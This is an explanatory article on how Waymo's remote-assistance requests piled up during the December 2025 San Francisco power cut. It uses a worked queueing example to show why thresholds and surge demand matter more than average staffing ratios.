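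On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco showed what can happen when many cars send requests at once. The cut affected 130,000 customers at its height, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally request a "confirmation check" before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. A "concentrated spike" in requests caused a backlog, and late responses sometimes added to congestion.

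SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a later hearing, describes more serious consequences. At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders.

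Waymo eventually told the whole fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to its depots in waves, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. This fleet-wide intervention used operators' time very efficiently, since one decision dealt with many cars, but it also ended the service.

### Who sets the intervention rate

Suppose a car's software estimates the certainty of its next manoeuvre and sends a request to a remote employee whenever the estimate falls below a threshold. The intervention rate then depends on how often the car meets difficult situations and where the company has set the threshold. The employee's trust in the car doesn't affect the number of requests.

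The company's decisions can therefore matter more than any employee's attitude. Future Transport News' *Waymo reflects on operations during San Francisco power outage* reports that Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution earlier in its deployment. After the power cut, it announced an update that would give cars information about regional outages and let them decide more independently. Requests at dark signals should then fall, even if no employee's opinion of the cars changes.

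Trust still matters once a request arrives. The employee is then in much the same position as participants in the vehicle-choice experiments, who had to accept or reject a recommendation. An employee who overtrusts the car may confirm its choice after a glance, while one who distrusts it may study every camera view. A long queue of requests also pushes employees to check more quickly, however much they trust the car.

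An employee who waits for requests won't discover a mistake the car makes with high confidence, because the car sends no request. Closer supervision doesn't have this weakness. Lowering the confidence a car needs to proceed without asking reduces unnecessary requests but lets more of these errors through. The update may well have been right for dark signals, since the cars had crossed 7,000 of them. But a fall in requests alone would not show that the cars had become safer.

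### How a good average hides a queue

A staffing level that is comfortable in normal conditions can quickly become inadequate during a disruption. In a hypothetical fleet, 12 agents supervise 1,000 cars, or about 83 cars each. Each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so together the agents can answer 24 a minute. If every car is driving and normally sends one request an hour, the fleet sends about 17 a minute. During a city-wide disruption, each car sends one every ten minutes, which raises the total to 100 a minute.

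| | Normal hour | Disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Cars per agent on duty | 83 | 83 |
| Driving time between a car's requests | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Requests per minute | 17 | 24 |
| Agents' utilization | 69% | 100% |
| Average wait for an agent | 1 to 2 seconds | About 31 minutes |
| Cars waiting or receiving help | About 9 | About 760 |

The disruption column shows where the system would settle if the disruption continued. Requests stop rising at 24 a minute because a waiting car can't send another. Only 240 cars would still be driving at any moment, because that is the most the agents can serve when each car sends a request every ten minutes. The outcome in a real city could be worse, because stationary cars block streets and create difficult situations for others, or better if the company called in more staff or parked the fleet early.

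In this example, agents who trusted the cars enough to answer in 15 seconds instead of 30 would keep 480 cars moving. Doubling the time between requests to 20 minutes would have the same effect. Agents need time to look at the pictures, which limits how quickly they can answer, but a software change can remove whole classes of request. This is probably why a company would adjust the threshold first.

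A large fleet is fairly easy to staff in normal conditions because one car's problems have little to do with another's, so the total demand for help stays fairly steady. A power cut gives every car in the area the same problem at once. Floods, mobile network failures and faulty software updates could do the same. For planning, the average number of requests is therefore less useful than the largest number likely to arrive together and the time a car can safely wait.

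Waymo's figure of 7,000 signals isn't enough to work out how large the spike in confirmation requests was. If cars had asked for confirmation at one signal in ten, they would have made 700 requests, and if they had asked at half of them, 3,500. Staffing may not explain all of the delay either. According to the report reposted by TechYes, sending video to an agent may need bandwidth that is hard to get during a large power cut.

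### What a staffing ratio leaves out

The day after the power cut, the same reporter looked for the number of remote assistants Waymo had available at a given time and could not find it. That number would be useful, but interpreting it would also require knowing how many requests arrive per hour, how long each takes, how long cars wait at the worst times, and how often agents reject what the car proposes.

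The ratio of cars to agents depends on whether it counts agents on duty or all agents employed. Keeping one seat occupied all week takes 168 hours, or more than four people working 40 hours each, so the invented fleet has 83 cars per agent on duty but only about 20 per agent employed. Comparing companies is harder still, because their remote staff do different jobs. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, robotaxi operators vary in how much they use remote access to monitor and control their vehicles. An agent who only answers questions can look after more cars than one who sometimes has to drive them.

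Drone delivery has prompted similar hopes. In the Oregon State University interview, Adams says that companies would like one person to be responsible for a hundred or more drones, but that this was not yet happening and US rules required specific approval for one person to monitor several. The OFFSET results make a hundred more plausible, although those drones flew in military airspace. Drones also can't wait for an answer as easily as cars, because hovering uses up the battery, whereas a car can stop, even if it blocks the street.

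None of these ratios measures trust. A company can raise the number of vehicles per agent because its vehicles have improved, it has lowered the threshold for requests, it accepts longer waits or it wants to save money. Its agents may have to work with the new ratio even if they think it is reckless.

A company could use its own records to study how much its agents rely on the automation. It could check how often, in both quiet and busy periods, they approve proposals that later prove wrong. Hasty, mistaken approvals in quiet periods would suggest overtrust rather than lack of time, though boredom and fatigue could have the same effect.
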